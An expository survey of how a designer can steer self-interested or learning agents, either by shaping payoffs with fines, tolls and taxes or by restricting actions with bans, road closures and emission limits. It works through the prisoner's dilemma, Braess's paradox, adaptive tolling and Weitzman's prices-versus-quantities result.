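# Steering Learned Agents: Shaping Their Objectives or Restricting Their Interactions

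## The two approaches and how to compare them

Economists and game theorists have long studied how to steer self-interested agents toward outcomes that are good for the group, and computer scientists have taken up the problem more recently. In this literature, an agent is any system that observes, chooses actions and pursues some objective, such as a driver, a firm, a pricing program or a language model that books travel for its user. When several agents interact, the group can do badly even if each agent does the best it can for itself. The designer, meaning whoever sets the rewards or rules for the group (such as a regulator, a platform or a software developer), has two broad ways to improve the outcome. *Objective shaping* changes the payoffs that the agents face or the objective that they hold. *Interaction restriction* limits what the agents may do, say or see, and whom they may deal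 with.

Comparing the two approaches means asking which works better, in what setting, and with what drawbacks. This is harder to answer for learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training or trial and error rather than hand-written rules, because we may not know exactly what objectives they have learned. But it is hard even when the objectives are known and there are only two agents.

### A dilemma in numbers

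Two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. These numbers are utilities, which rank the outcomes for each agent, and each agent acts as if it were maximizing its own. Defecting gives an agent more whether its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, although both agents would prefer it.

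In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose when all do so. This one is the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous example. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) points out that even an agent that fully understands the dilemma gains by defecting, unless it can punish its partner in later rounds or make a binding agreement, and neither is possible in a single round.

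The usual measure of how well the group does is social welfare, often the sum of the agents' utilities, which is 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "welfare" for an aggregate of how far the agents achieve their objectives, whatever those are, so the word implies nothing about wellbeing.

If the designer fines defection, the fine must exceed 2 to make both agents cooperate, because 2 is the most an agent can gain by defecting. With a fine below 1, both agents still defect and also pay the fine. With a fine between 1 and 2, defecting is worthwhile only against a cooperator, so if neither agent randomises, they settle into an equilibrium in which one exploits the other. The designer can instead remove defection, which leaves cooperation as the only available action.

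| | No intervention | Fine of 1.5 | Fine of 3 | Defection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 5, 0 | 3.5, 0 | 2, 0 | not possible |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 | not possible |
| Nash equilibrium | both defect | one defects | both cooperate | both cooperate |

A fine of 3 deters everyone, so the result is the same as under the ban. Both remedies are examples of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works out which rules would produce it. A mechanism specifies the actions available to each agent, which a ban changes, and the outcome of each combination of actions, which a fine changes.

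A learning agent's reward is the signal it receives during training or operation. This signal need not equal the utility that the trained agent acts on. For example, a designer who subtracts 3 from the reward for defecting changes the signal, but may not change how the agent itself ranks outcomes.

### The restricted game

*Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (Oesterle and Sharon, 2022) defines the ban formally. A game consists of a set of players, a set *A* of actions open to all of them, and a utility function for each player. A restriction is any subset *R* of *A*. The restricted game has the same players and utility functions, but the players choose from *R* instead of *A*. The agents themselves do not change and continue to optimise as before.

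Two firms each decide how much of a good to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. With no restriction, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1296. If neither may produce more than 27, each produces 27 and earns 1458. A lone decision-maker who chooses well could never gain from having fewer options, but both firms gain here because the limit also applies to each one's rival.

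The same example shows why it matters whose utilities are counted. The cap, which a competition authority would call a cartel, raised the two firms' combined profit by 324. But it also raised the price from 48 to 66, which cut consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay) from 2592 to 1458, a loss of 1134.

Restrictions can also backfire on the designer's own measure. Oesterle and Sharon note that a ban can shift the equilibria arbitrarily, for better or worse. The new equilibrium need not be close to the old one, at the boundary of what is still allowed, and there may be no equilibrium at all. They prove that if a ban leaves the worst existing equilibrium available, it remains an equilibrium of the restricted game, so the ban cannot raise the welfare the designer is guaranteed. To raise it, the ban must remove an action that some agent takes in that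 worst equilibrium.

### Where a designer can intervene

Besides payoffs and actions, a designer can control what each agent sees of the others' behaviour and what the agents may tell one another. A designer can also control partners, by deciding who meets whom or by letting agents refuse to deal with a known defector. Whether agents need more contact or less depends on the case, since firms that fix prices are cooperating too well. According to Oesterle, a governor outside both the agents and their environment can intervene in two ways, by changing what the agents perceive or by changing how they act, and limits on messages and partners do both.

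Shaping can be external or internal. External shaping uses payments, taxes or fines and leaves the agent's own objective unchanged. Internal shaping tries to change the objective itself, through training or instruction. A military example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, which Bench-Capon uses in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, shows both forms alongside restriction. Two machine gunners have to delay the enemy until reinforcements arrive. If both run, both are taken prisoner. If one runs, he escapes and the other dies. If both stay, both may survive. Each does better by running, whatever the other does. The army can chain the gunners to their guns, which is restriction. It can shoot deserters, which is external shaping, because a gunner still wants above all to live but staying is now his only chance of survival. Or it can train soldiers to prefer death to dishonour,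 which is internal shaping.

The same division appears in writing about AI risk. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists the design of agents' intrinsic motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation as separate countermeasures. Not every designer can use all of them. Hammond and colleagues doubt that modifying agents' objectives will help when private, self-interested parties build the agents independently. They consider it more feasible to remove dispositions such as vengefulness by changing the training data and training process. They also describe methods in which a designer, or the agents themselves, reward cooperation by transferring utility directly.

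### Impossible, or merely expensive

Computer scientists who write rules for groups of programs have an older, similar distinction. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre represent a game as a tree of moves, some of which end in a violation. *Regimentation* removes those branches. *Enforcement* keeps them but changes the payoffs at the ends of the tree so that obeying has a higher payoff than violating. A violation is then irrational but still possible.

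Some rules can only be enforced, because violations cannot be made impossible. A library, for example, cannot make it impossible to keep a book for longer than two weeks. Even when lawmakers could make violations impossible, they may prefer enforcement, because they cannot foresee every circumstance and an agent may have good reason to break the rule. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues go further, arguing that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. They would have monitors sanction direct violations but waive the sanction for justified exceptions.

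Enforcement usually needs an enforcer, though, and the enforcer is another agent with its own payoffs. As Grossi and colleagues point out, the designer then needs a rule to make the enforcer punish violations, that rule needs enforcing too, and so on. The regress stops only at a level where violation is impossible or the penalty applies automatically.

The classic theory of restriction for artificial agents does not address this difficulty. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each with a different programmer. They define a *social law* as a set of constraints, each pairing an action with the condition under which the law forbids it. The simplest example is "keep to the right", which rules out some routes but lets every programmer assume that robots won't collide head-on.

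Shoham and Tennenholtz compare two such laws for robots on a square grid *n* cells wide. The stricter law sends every robot round a single fixed loop through all the cells. This prevents collisions, but on a grid 1000 cells wide the loop is a million steps long, and a robot may have to travel most of it to reach the cell next door. The more elaborate law lays out one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a fixed routine inside the small blocks between the lanes. Designing it took more knowledge of what the robots could perceive, and it works for a modest number of robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. Under this law, a trip that takes a lone robot *t* steps takes about *t* + 2*n*, so on the same grid a trip of 1000 steps becomes one of roughly 3000.

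All these guarantees hold, in their words, "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when different people design the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow, and that the theory had neglected whether laws are stable. A social law restricts agents only where something in the environment makes breaking it impossible, and elsewhere they can choose whether to follow it.

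### When a ban equals a large fine

For an agent that responds to payoffs, a large enough fine has the same effect as a ban. Suppose *d* is a forbidden action and *a* is any permitted action. Let *g* be the most by which the payoff from *d* can exceed the payoff from *a*, whatever the other agents do. If the fine *F* is larger than *g*, then *d* is always worse than *a* and the agent never chooses it. The fine doesn't change the payoffs among the permitted actions, so the game with the fine has the same Nash equilibria as the restricted game. In the dilemma, *g* is 2, which gives the threshold stated earlier.

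When the designer misses some violations, the equivalence still holds, but the fine has to be larger. If the designer catches one violation in ten, an agent that maximizes expected utility discounts the fine to a tenth, so *F* has to exceed 20. Bench-Capon uses speeding, which often goes undetected, to make the same point that a smaller risk of detection requires a larger sanction.

The equivalence fails when the fine does not enter the agent's utility. An agent in the dilemma that ranks outcomes by the original payoffs alone, and puts no weight on money, will defect however large the fine. If the designer removes defection from the environment, the same agent cooperates because it has no other option, and the designer does not need to know its objective. Less extreme cases are more common. An agent may value the act more than the designer supposed, like the motorists in Bench-Capon's account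 who think parking fines worth paying, or it may own too little to pay. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to incur a fine, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid it, which is unnecessary if the action was never available.

### Sorting mixed cases

Real interventions often mix the approaches. The library in Grossi and colleagues' paper penalizes late borrowers and also refuses to lend them more books. A workable rule is to classify an intervention by what it changes at the moment the agent chooses. If the act is still possible but less profitable, the intervention is external shaping, as with a fine, a tax or a road toll. If the act is no longer possible, the intervention is restriction, as with a closed road, a suspension from trading or the library's refusal to lend. If the act is as possible and profitable as before, and the designer has only told the agent not to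 do it, the written prohibition is an attempt at internal shaping, which works to the extent that the agent comes to care about complying.

The rule does not sort every case cleanly. A suspension restricts an agent once imposed, but the threat of suspension also deters an agent that looks ahead, because it considers the profits it would lose. Grossi and colleagues describe rules under which an agent may act, but the system reverses the action if its result is forbidden. These rules count as restriction because the agent cannot keep the result. Some written rules work without penalties or any change in what agents want. For example, once drivers expect one another to keep to the right, doing so is in everyone's interest. Expecting others to comply does not create this shared interest in a social dilemma, because an agent gains by defecting even when everyone else complies.

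### What to compare

The obvious way to compare the two approaches is by the welfare the group reaches under each, using a measure that states whose utilities count. When a game has several equilibria, the designer cannot choose which one the agents reach, so Oesterle and Sharon score a restriction by the welfare of the worst equilibrium it allows. A fine that one agent pays to another does not count as a loss to the group, because the money stays within it.

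A comparison must also cover what the designer needs to know. Oesterle sees it as an advantage of restriction that the governor need not know the agents' reward functions. This is true of enforcing a ban, but much less so of choosing one. Oesterle and Sharon's proposed search method relies on a procedure that finds the equilibria of each restricted game, and they say that a designer who doesn't know the utilities would have to derive them from observation. To set a fine that deters, the designer needs to know at least an upper bound on *g*.

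Steering by payment can consume any amount of money, though a fine that deters everybody collects nothing and costs only the policing. Restriction can prevent agents from doing useful things, because a designer usually wants to prevent an outcome but a rule can only forbid actions. Most trains that enter a single-track tunnel do not crash, for example, but the rule has to hold back every train that might. Careful design reduces this loss. In the two-firm market, a full cap is unnecessary because a ban on quantities between 27 and 54 is enough. A firm whose rival produces 27 earns 1458 whether it produces 27 or 54, so it gains nothing by producing above the banned range. The ban removes a quarter of the possible quantities.

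The two approaches can also be compared on fairness between agents. If the designer may restrict each agent separately, the problem becomes trivial, because the designer can leave every agent a single action and dictate the result. Oesterle and Sharon therefore insist that all agents have the same set of allowed actions, and they object that reward-shaping methods often assume the designer may treat agents differently. Uniform rules are unlikely to suffice where the best outcome needs agents to do different things, and they can still burden some agents more than others. For example, a priority rule for Bench-Capon's tunnel makes the eastbound train wait every time.

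The enforceability of a written ban depends on who detects a violation, who acts on it, and what makes that party do its job. A ban built into software needs none of this as long as the agent cannot get around it.

The last test is what happens when the intervention stops. Fines and restrictions do not change the agents' utilities, so once they are removed, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium of the dilemma, although an agent that learned under the old rules may take a while to discover it. If internal shaping changed the agent's objective, its effect would continue after the intervention stopped, but a designer who cannot read that objective cannot be sure before stopping whether it has changed.

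## Road traffic: tolls or closed roads

A road authority that wants drivers to avoid a road can charge a toll for it (external shaping) or close it (restriction). We can compare the two directly because both affect the same choice in the same network. The usual measure of welfare is drivers' total travel time, but there is dispute over whether tolls should also count as a loss.

### Braess's paradox

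In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey longer. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) uses a simple version. One unit of traffic travels from a start to a destination, divided among so many drivers that no single driver affects the delays. Each driver takes the quickest route given what the others do. The upper route starts on a narrow road, where the delay equals the share *x* of all traffic using it, and finishes on a wide road, where the delay is always 1. The lower route starts on a wide road and finishes on a narrow one. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

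Now the authority opens a shortcut between the two routes. It has no delay, and it lets a driver take both narrow roads and neither wide one. Since *x* is at most 1, a narrow road never takes longer than a wide one, so the shortcut is never slower than the old routes. Everyone ends up taking it, so each narrow road carries all the traffic and each journey takes 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody gains by switching back to an old route, because those now take 2 as well.

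If the authority closes the shortcut, journeys take 1.5 units of time again. A toll on the shortcut worth 0.5 units has the same effect. When drivers divide evenly between the old routes, taking the shortcut means 0.5 + 0.5 in travel time plus the 0.5 toll, which is no better than the 1.5 on an old route, so nobody uses the shortcut or pays the toll.

A toll *t* below 0.5 also helps. A share 1 − 2*t* of the drivers still take the shortcut, but time plus toll falls to 2 − *t* for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a small fine left both agents defecting and poorer. To make the shortcut unattractive *whatever* the others do, the toll has to exceed 1, because the shortcut saves a driver that much when the second narrow road is empty. A toll of 0.5 is enough at the equilibrium because that road is then half full.

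### The marginal-cost toll

Economists usually recommend a different toll, one that charges each driver for the delay he causes to others. This is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed it for roads in 1920. Suppose a road carries traffic *x* and has delay *ℓ*(*x*). The drivers on it together spend *x* · *ℓ*(*x*). If a little more traffic joins, this total grows at the rate

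*ℓ*(*x*) + *x* · *ℓ*′(*x*).

The first term is the joining driver's own delay. The second, the marginal-cost toll, is the slowdown *ℓ*′(*x*) multiplied by the number of drivers it affects. A driver who pays the toll bears all the travel time he adds for everyone.

In the traffic pattern with the least total travel time, moving a few drivers from one route to another cannot reduce the total. One more driver must therefore add the same amount to the total on every route in use, and at least as much on any unused route. If the authority sets each toll to reflect the delay that one more driver would cause others in that pattern, no driver can reduce their own combined time and toll by switching routes. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium under the tolls.

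In Braess's network the wide roads and the shortcut have constant delays, so *ℓ*′ is 0 and they are free. On the narrow roads *ℓ*(*x*) = *x* and *ℓ*′ is 1, and half the traffic uses each in the best pattern, so the toll is 0.5. Each of the old routes includes one narrow road. Every driver travels for 1.5 and pays 0.5, and is no better off than with the free shortcut. The averages per driver are:

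| | Travel time | Toll paid | Time plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut open and free | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut closed | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Toll of 0.25 on the shortcut | 1.625 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| Toll of 0.5 on the shortcut | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Marginal-cost tolls | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the authority can refund the money, for example by paying every driver 0.5 regardless of route, the marginal-cost tolls do as well as the closure. Cole and colleagues are interested in cases where refunds are impractical or impossible. For example, the authority might deliberately slow a road down instead of charging money, and it can't return the time drivers lose.

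### When tolls count as a cost

Cole and colleagues prove that when every delay function is linear, of the form *ax* + *b*, marginal-cost tolls never reduce drivers' time plus toll below their travel time without tolls. If a road carries traffic *x*\* in the best pattern, its toll is *ax*\*, so its time plus toll is 2*ax*\* + *b*. An untolled road with slope 2*a* would have the same delay at that traffic. If every slope in the network were doubled, half the traffic would meet the same delays as the full traffic does in the original network. Adding the other half cannot shorten the equilibrium travel time, so time plus toll in the tolled network is at least as high as travel time in the original one.

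The same holds when every delay has the form *ax*^*p* + *b* with one common exponent *p*. Other delay functions allow exceptions, but the one they found uses delays resembling step functions, and they call it contrived.

This counts against one particular toll, and an authority could choose better ones. A large enough toll empties a road, so well-chosen tolls can always match a closure. Whether they can do better depends on the delays, and Cole and colleagues prove that they cannot when delays are linear. Every network with linear delays has a best set of tolls that leaves each road either free or unused, so closing the unused roads gives the same result. The gain from either remedy is also limited in these networks, because the cost without intervention is never more than 4/3 of the cost under the best tolls. Braess's network reaches that limit, with a cost of 2 without intervention and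 1.5 under the best tolls.

For general delays the limit is much looser. In a network with *n* junctions (including the start and the destination), tolls can reduce the cost by a factor of at most *n*/2, rounded down. Closures can achieve the same factor in some networks, but in others tolls beat the best closure by that factor.

The smallest example of their construction has the same four-junction layout as Braess's network and carries two units of traffic. The narrow roads have no delay up to 1.5 units of traffic, after which the delay climbs, reaching 1 at two units. The wide roads have a delay of 1 up to half a unit and 2 just beyond that. If the shortcut is free, everyone takes it and each journey has a delay of 2. If the shortcut is closed, each wide road has to carry a full unit, and each journey still has a delay of 2. Closing other roads does not help either. If the shortcut has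 a toll of 1, one unit of traffic takes it and has no delay, while half a unit takes each of the two routes that avoid it and has a delay of 1, so delay and toll add up to 1 for everyone.

The toll works better than a closure here because total delay is lowest when some drivers, but not all, use the shortcut, and a closure removes everybody. A more flexible restriction could do better. Oesterle suggests random restrictions, such as a freeway entrance that is open 30% of the time, with a separate draw for each car. In the example, the authority could admit a random half of the drivers to the shortcut. They would have no delay and the rest would have a delay of 1, for an average of 0.5. The toll produces the same delays, but drivers also pay 0.5 on average. If the revenue is lost, drivers therefore lose half as much in total under the lottery as under the toll. If the authority refunds the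 revenue, the two are equal. The lottery treats drivers unequally on any given day, but the differences even out over many days.

Neither remedy is easy to compute for a large network. Cole and colleagues show that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee tolls within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best, even with linear delays. Charging nothing already comes within 4/3, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than leaving the network alone does. Oesterle cites a similar result for closures in general networks, with a factor of *n*/2.

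### Searching for the best restriction

Oesterle and Sharon prefer restriction, despite the theoretical power of tolls. They object to reward-shaping methods for assuming unequal treatment of agents, partly because the designer may be unable to tell the agents apart. They also object that these methods assume the designer can change rewards at will, which in practice may cost any amount of money.

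Neither objection rules out road tolls. The toll of 0.5 on Braess's shortcut costs the authority nothing and collects nothing, and a toll booth can charge every driver the same amount without identifying them. The objection about unequal treatment is stronger if it concerns a toll's effects, because a charge that one driver barely notices may force another onto a slower road.

Their version of Braess's paradox has two players, each choosing an action *a*, *b* or *c*, where *b* corresponds to the shortcut. Action *b* is the best response whatever the other player does, so both choose it and each gets 1. If the designer bans *b* for both players, there are two equilibria. In each, one player chooses *a*, the other chooses *c*, and both get 2.

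The highest total is 5, which the players reach when exactly one of them takes *b*. No ban that applies equally to both can produce this, because if *b* is available to one player it is available to the other, and both will take it. But it is not clear that the extra point of welfare is worth pursuing, because one player would do very well and the other would gain nothing from the arrangement. Since *b* is the best response to *b*, the player who avoids it gets at most 1, which leaves at least 4 for the other.

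A designer can try every ban when there are only three actions, but a continuous range of actions allows infinitely many bans. Oesterle and Sharon search these with an algorithm called SOAR, the Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor. SOAR starts with the unrestricted game and finds the equilibrium with the lowest welfare. For each action played in that equilibrium, it creates a candidate restriction by banning a small interval around the action. It then finds the worst equilibrium under each candidate and bans further intervals, continuing until no actions remain. SOAR can skip bans that remove none of the worst equilibrium's actions, because they leave that equilibrium in place and so cannot help. It returns the candidate whose worst equilibrium has the highest welfare. SOAR always finds the best restriction if the intervals are small enough and every restricted game has an equilibrium.

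SOAR relies on an *oracle*, a procedure that must return the worst equilibrium for every candidate ban. Oesterle and Sharon show how to build one for quadratic utility functions, but the designer must supply the functions. In his thesis, where the algorithm appears under another name, Oesterle lists the need to know the agents' rewards exactly as a disadvantage.

A continuous version of the Braess game shows how much a ban may depend on this knowledge. Each of two players decides what fraction of its traffic to send down the selfish central route, and player 1's utility is

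*u*₁ = −4*x*₁² + (*b* − 5)*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ + 17,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two fractions and *b* sets how attractive the central route is. Player 2's utility is the mirror image. When *b* is 7, each player sends a quarter of its traffic down the central route, and the total utility is 32.5. The best restriction bans every fraction between 0 and a half, which is half of the available choices. The players then have nothing to gain by using the central route, and the total rises to 34. When *b* is 13, the best restriction instead bans everything between a half and 2, which in practice means anything above a half. SOAR's results approximately match these calculated restrictions, but it needs the value of *b* to find them.

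The term −4*x*₂ means that each unit of traffic one player sends down the central route lowers the other player's payoff by 4. A toll of 4 per unit on that route makes each player take full account of this harm, so the players settle on the best fractions for every value of *b*. The designer has to know the harm, but not how much each player values the route. At *b* = 7 nobody pays the toll. At *b* = 13 each player sends half its traffic down the central route and pays 2, which matters only if the money is lost. A fixed toll will not work this well everywhere, since the harm per unit often depends on how much traffic there is.

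Designers could also learn which road to close by trial and error. In another experiment in the thesis, Oesterle trained a reinforcement-learning program to open and close the five roads of a Braess network. Its input was the current delays and its reward was the drivers' welfare, with no access to an oracle. The program learned to close the shortcut, which cut the average journey from about 17 time steps to about 15. Training took several hundred thousand steps and included many closures that made traffic worse. The drivers in the experiment always took the quickest route available. Real drivers who were still adjusting would make each trial slower and its results harder to interpret.

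### Closures against adaptive tolls

Oesterle also compares closures and tolls in simulated traffic, where drivers choose their next road at each junction. The delay on a road carrying *f* cars is *a* + *b*(*f*/*c*)^*d*, a standard formula in traffic engineering, where *a* is the travel time on the empty road and *c* is the road's capacity. The comparison covers three conditions: no intervention, closing the roads already known to cause the problem, and Δ-tolling, a scheme that Guni Sharon and colleagues introduced in 2017.

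Δ-tolling approximates the marginal-cost toll from observed delays. Applying the formula *x* · *ℓ*′(*x*) to the delay function gives *d* · *b*(*f*/*c*)^*d*, which is *d* times the difference between the current delay and the delay on an empty road. The authority therefore needs to know the exponent *d* and observe the delay on each road, but it doesn't need to know drivers' destinations. Each new toll is a weighted average of this amount and the previous toll, which prevents sudden jumps.

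The case for intervening continuously rather than once comes from a network that combines two Braess paradoxes. Some drivers travel from junction 0 to junction 3, and others from A to B. The average journey, in time steps, depends on who is on the road:

| Main demand | All roads open | Road 1–2 closed | Roads 0–2 and 1–2 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| From A to B | 25 | 26 | 24 |

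Closing road 1–2 helps one group but slows the other. An authority that closes it permanently based on one morning's traffic may therefore make evening traffic worse.

Oesterle's main comparison used two kinds of network. On a random network of 59 junctions, closures and tolls each reduced average travel time by about 3% over ten runs. On a family of larger Braess networks, with five runs for each of 21 patterns of demand, both remedies reduced travel time, and closures reduced it by a few percentage points more than tolls did.

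Counting tolls as a cost made them look much worse on the Braess networks, as expected from the theorem about linear delays. All the delays in those networks are constant or linear, and marginal-cost tolls on such roads cannot reduce time plus toll, at least if drivers value money equally.

The travel times do not show that closures are better in general, for two reasons. First, Oesterle already knew which roads to close on the Braess networks, and picked the random network because closing one of its roads helped, whereas Δ-tolling had to work from congestion alone. Second, Δ-tolling cannot charge for the shortcut that causes the problem in a Braess network. The shortcut has a constant delay, so its marginal-cost toll is always zero, and the scheme has to discourage drivers indirectly by charging for the roads that lead to it. A direct toll on the shortcut would have been a closer comparison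 to closing it.

Oesterle calls a remedy fair if travel time does not depend on how much weight a driver gives to money. A driver with a weight of 2 treated a toll of 1 like two extra steps of travel, and a driver with a weight of 0 ignored tolls. On the random network, the weight made almost no difference to travel time under closures or without intervention. Under tolls, each extra unit of weight was associated with about 0.74 more steps of travel, so a driver with the highest weight, 5, would take nearly four steps longer than one with a weight of 0, on journeys averaging about 17 steps. On the Braess networks, the direction of the effect depended on the pattern of demand, and the drivers who cared least about money sometimes had slower journeys.

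In Braess's original network, the disadvantage can arise even when a toll is nearly as efficient as a closure. Suppose a quarter of drivers are indifferent to cost and the authority charges 0.5 for the shortcut. Those drivers take the shortcut, while the others divide between the old routes, so each narrow road carries 0.625 of the traffic. The average journey takes about 1.53, barely more than the 1.5 under a closure, but the drivers who take the shortcut travel for 1.25 and everyone else for 1.625.

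Some drivers on the slower route may prefer a longer journey to paying the toll, so a gap in travel time does not fully measure unfairness. But if drivers who care more about saving money do so mostly because they have less of it, tolls give poorer drivers the longer journeys, and closing a road avoids this.

### Steering drivers by what they see

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, try to steer drivers without tolls or closures. A central recommender chooses which signal each driver sees. The signals don't have to name routes and could just as well be colours. The drivers are Q-learners, a simple kind of reinforcement-learning agent. Each driver keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of signal and route. It usually takes the route with the highest value for the signal it received, but occasionally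 tries another at random. After each journey, it adjusts the estimate based on how long the journey took.

The recommender leaves every road open and free, and changes only the information that drivers respond to. It can pick a signal under which a particular driver currently prefers one of the old routes, or one under which a disappointing trip on the shortcut will most lower the driver's estimate of it. Carissimo and colleagues describe this as tricking the learners into believing that the shortcut is worse than it is. The signals have to keep changing, because a driver that always gets the same one uses the same row of its table every time and learns as if there were no recommender.

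They tested this on Braess's network with 100 to 900 drivers and 3 to 93 signals, averaging 40 runs of 10,000 steps for each setting. Random exploration faded to zero during each run. Without recommendations, the drivers' average journey time was below the equilibrium of 2. Random signals made journeys longer, and with only three of them the average reached the equilibrium. With three well-chosen signals, journeys took about as long as with no recommender. With 93, the average came very close to the optimum of 1.5.

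But the recommender in these experiments knows every driver's table of values, an assumption that Carissimo and colleagues call unrealistic and treat as a best case. This method requires far more information than a toll or a closure, because the authority must know what each driver has learned as well as the delays on the road. It also relies on misleading drivers. When the signals were recommended routes, the recommender that produced the shortest journeys often told drivers to take routes that it knew they had learned not to follow. A version that avoided such advice where possible kept the drivers' trust but generally shortened journeys by less.

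Carissimo and colleagues conjecture that recommendations cannot steer *no-regret learners*, so they would expect their method to fail on drivers who learn this way. In the long run, a no-regret learner does as well on average as its best single fixed action would have done. On Braess's network that action is always the shortcut, because it is never slower than the alternatives. A driver who keeps taking an old route while the shortcut is faster accumulates regret, whatever signals the driver sees, which supports the conjecture.

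Adaptive tolls partly address these difficulties. A toll changes which route is actually best, so it can steer drivers without keeping them mistaken, and Carissimo and colleagues accept that changed rewards can steer no-regret learners. Δ-tolling adjusts to drivers' behaviour using observed delays, without access to their tables. However, the drivers in Oesterle's simulations responded to current delays and tolls by a fixed rule, so the results do not show how well Δ-tolling works when drivers learn while the tolls are changing.

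Carissimo and colleagues also argue that road pricing on real roads has succeeded mainly by reducing the number of journeys, especially where public transport is available, and that its effect on route choice is much harder to establish. All the models above hold the amount of traffic fixed, so they leave out the benefit of fewer journeys. If a real toll cuts travel times because some people take the train, that does not confirm that it has moved the remaining drivers onto better routes.

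## Pollution: a tax or a limit when costs are unknown

A regulator who wants a factory to pollute less can tax each tonne it emits, which is external shaping, or set a maximum, which is restriction. If the regulator knew what each cut in emissions would cost the factory, the choice would hardly matter, because for any sensible limit, some tax would lead the factory to emit the same amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator must decide without knowing the costs.

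Economists at the time leaned towards taxes. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, called the case for charging polluters very compelling, at least in principle. Weitzman thought theory gave little support to a general preference for prices. He pointed out that companies could run their own divisions by setting internal prices and letting each division maximise profit, but almost never do. He admitted that this proves little, since a company may exist because its parts affect one another in ways that prices don't reflect.

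### One factory

A factory emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant a day if nobody intervenes. Let *q* be the number of tonnes it cuts. Its marginal cost, meaning the cost of cutting a little more, is 10 + 2*q* + *θ*. The regulator knows this formula but not the value of *θ*, which is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The factory knows *θ* when it decides how much to cut. The average of *θ* is 0 and its variance *s*², the average of *θ*², is 4.

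The regulator also knows the marginal benefit of cleaner air, which is 25 − *q*. Social welfare here is the total benefit minus the cost of the cuts, not counting the tax. At the average cost, marginal benefit and marginal cost are both 20 when the factory cuts 5 tonnes. The best limit is therefore 5 tonnes of emissions, and the best tax is 20 per tonne. This is a Pigouvian tax, like the marginal-cost toll on roads.

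Under the tax, the factory keeps cutting until a further cut would cost more than 20. It emits 6 tonnes when its costs are high and 4 when they are low. Under the limit it emits 5 in both cases. A regulator who knew *θ* would choose 5.67 tonnes when costs are high and 4.33 when they are low. Emissions therefore respond too strongly to costs under the tax and not at all under the limit, and the limit's error is larger in this case.

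Suppose instead that the marginal benefit is 40 − 4*q*. It is still 20 at the planned cut, so the best tax, the best limit and the factory's behaviour all stay the same. But the ideal emissions are now closer to 5, so the limit is more accurate.

| | Limit of 5 | Tax of 20 | Ideal, marginal benefit 25 − *q* | Ideal, marginal benefit 40 − 4*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions when costs are high | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.33 |
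| Emissions when costs are low | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 4.67 |

### Deriving the advantage of the tax

Let *x* be the amount the factory cuts beyond the planned level, *c* the slope of marginal cost, and *b* the steepness with which marginal benefit falls. If *m* is the value that marginal benefit and average marginal cost share at the planned level, then

marginal benefit = *m* − *bx*,

marginal cost = *m* + *θ* + *cx*.

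Adding these up from the planned level to *x* gives an extra benefit of *mx* − *bx*²/2 and an extra cost of (*m* + *θ*)*x* + *cx*²/2. Compared with the limit, under which *x* is 0, welfare changes by

−*θx* − (*b* + *c*)*x*²/2.

Under a tax of *m*, the factory cuts until *m* + *θ* + *cx* = *m*, so *x* = −*θ*/*c*. Putting this into the previous expression gives

*θ*²/*c* − (*b* + *c*)*θ*²/(2*c*²) = *θ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

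The regulator doesn't know *θ*, but the average of *θ*² is *s*². The expected advantage of the tax over the limit is therefore

*s*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

In both versions of the example, *c* is 2 and *s*² is 4. When *b* is 1, the formula gives 4 × 1/8, so the tax is better by 0.5. When *b* is 4, it gives 4 × (−2)/8, so the limit is better by 1. No other flat tax rate would do better than *m*, because changing the rate moves the average cut away from the planned level without changing how strongly the factory responds to its costs.

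The tax is better whenever *c* is larger than *b*, and greater uncertainty about costs increases the advantage of whichever instrument is better. Uncertainty about the benefit does not appear in the formula, because neither a flat tax nor a limit can adjust to it. Adar and Griffin (1976), comparing taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights, likewise found that only some types of uncertainty should affect the choice.

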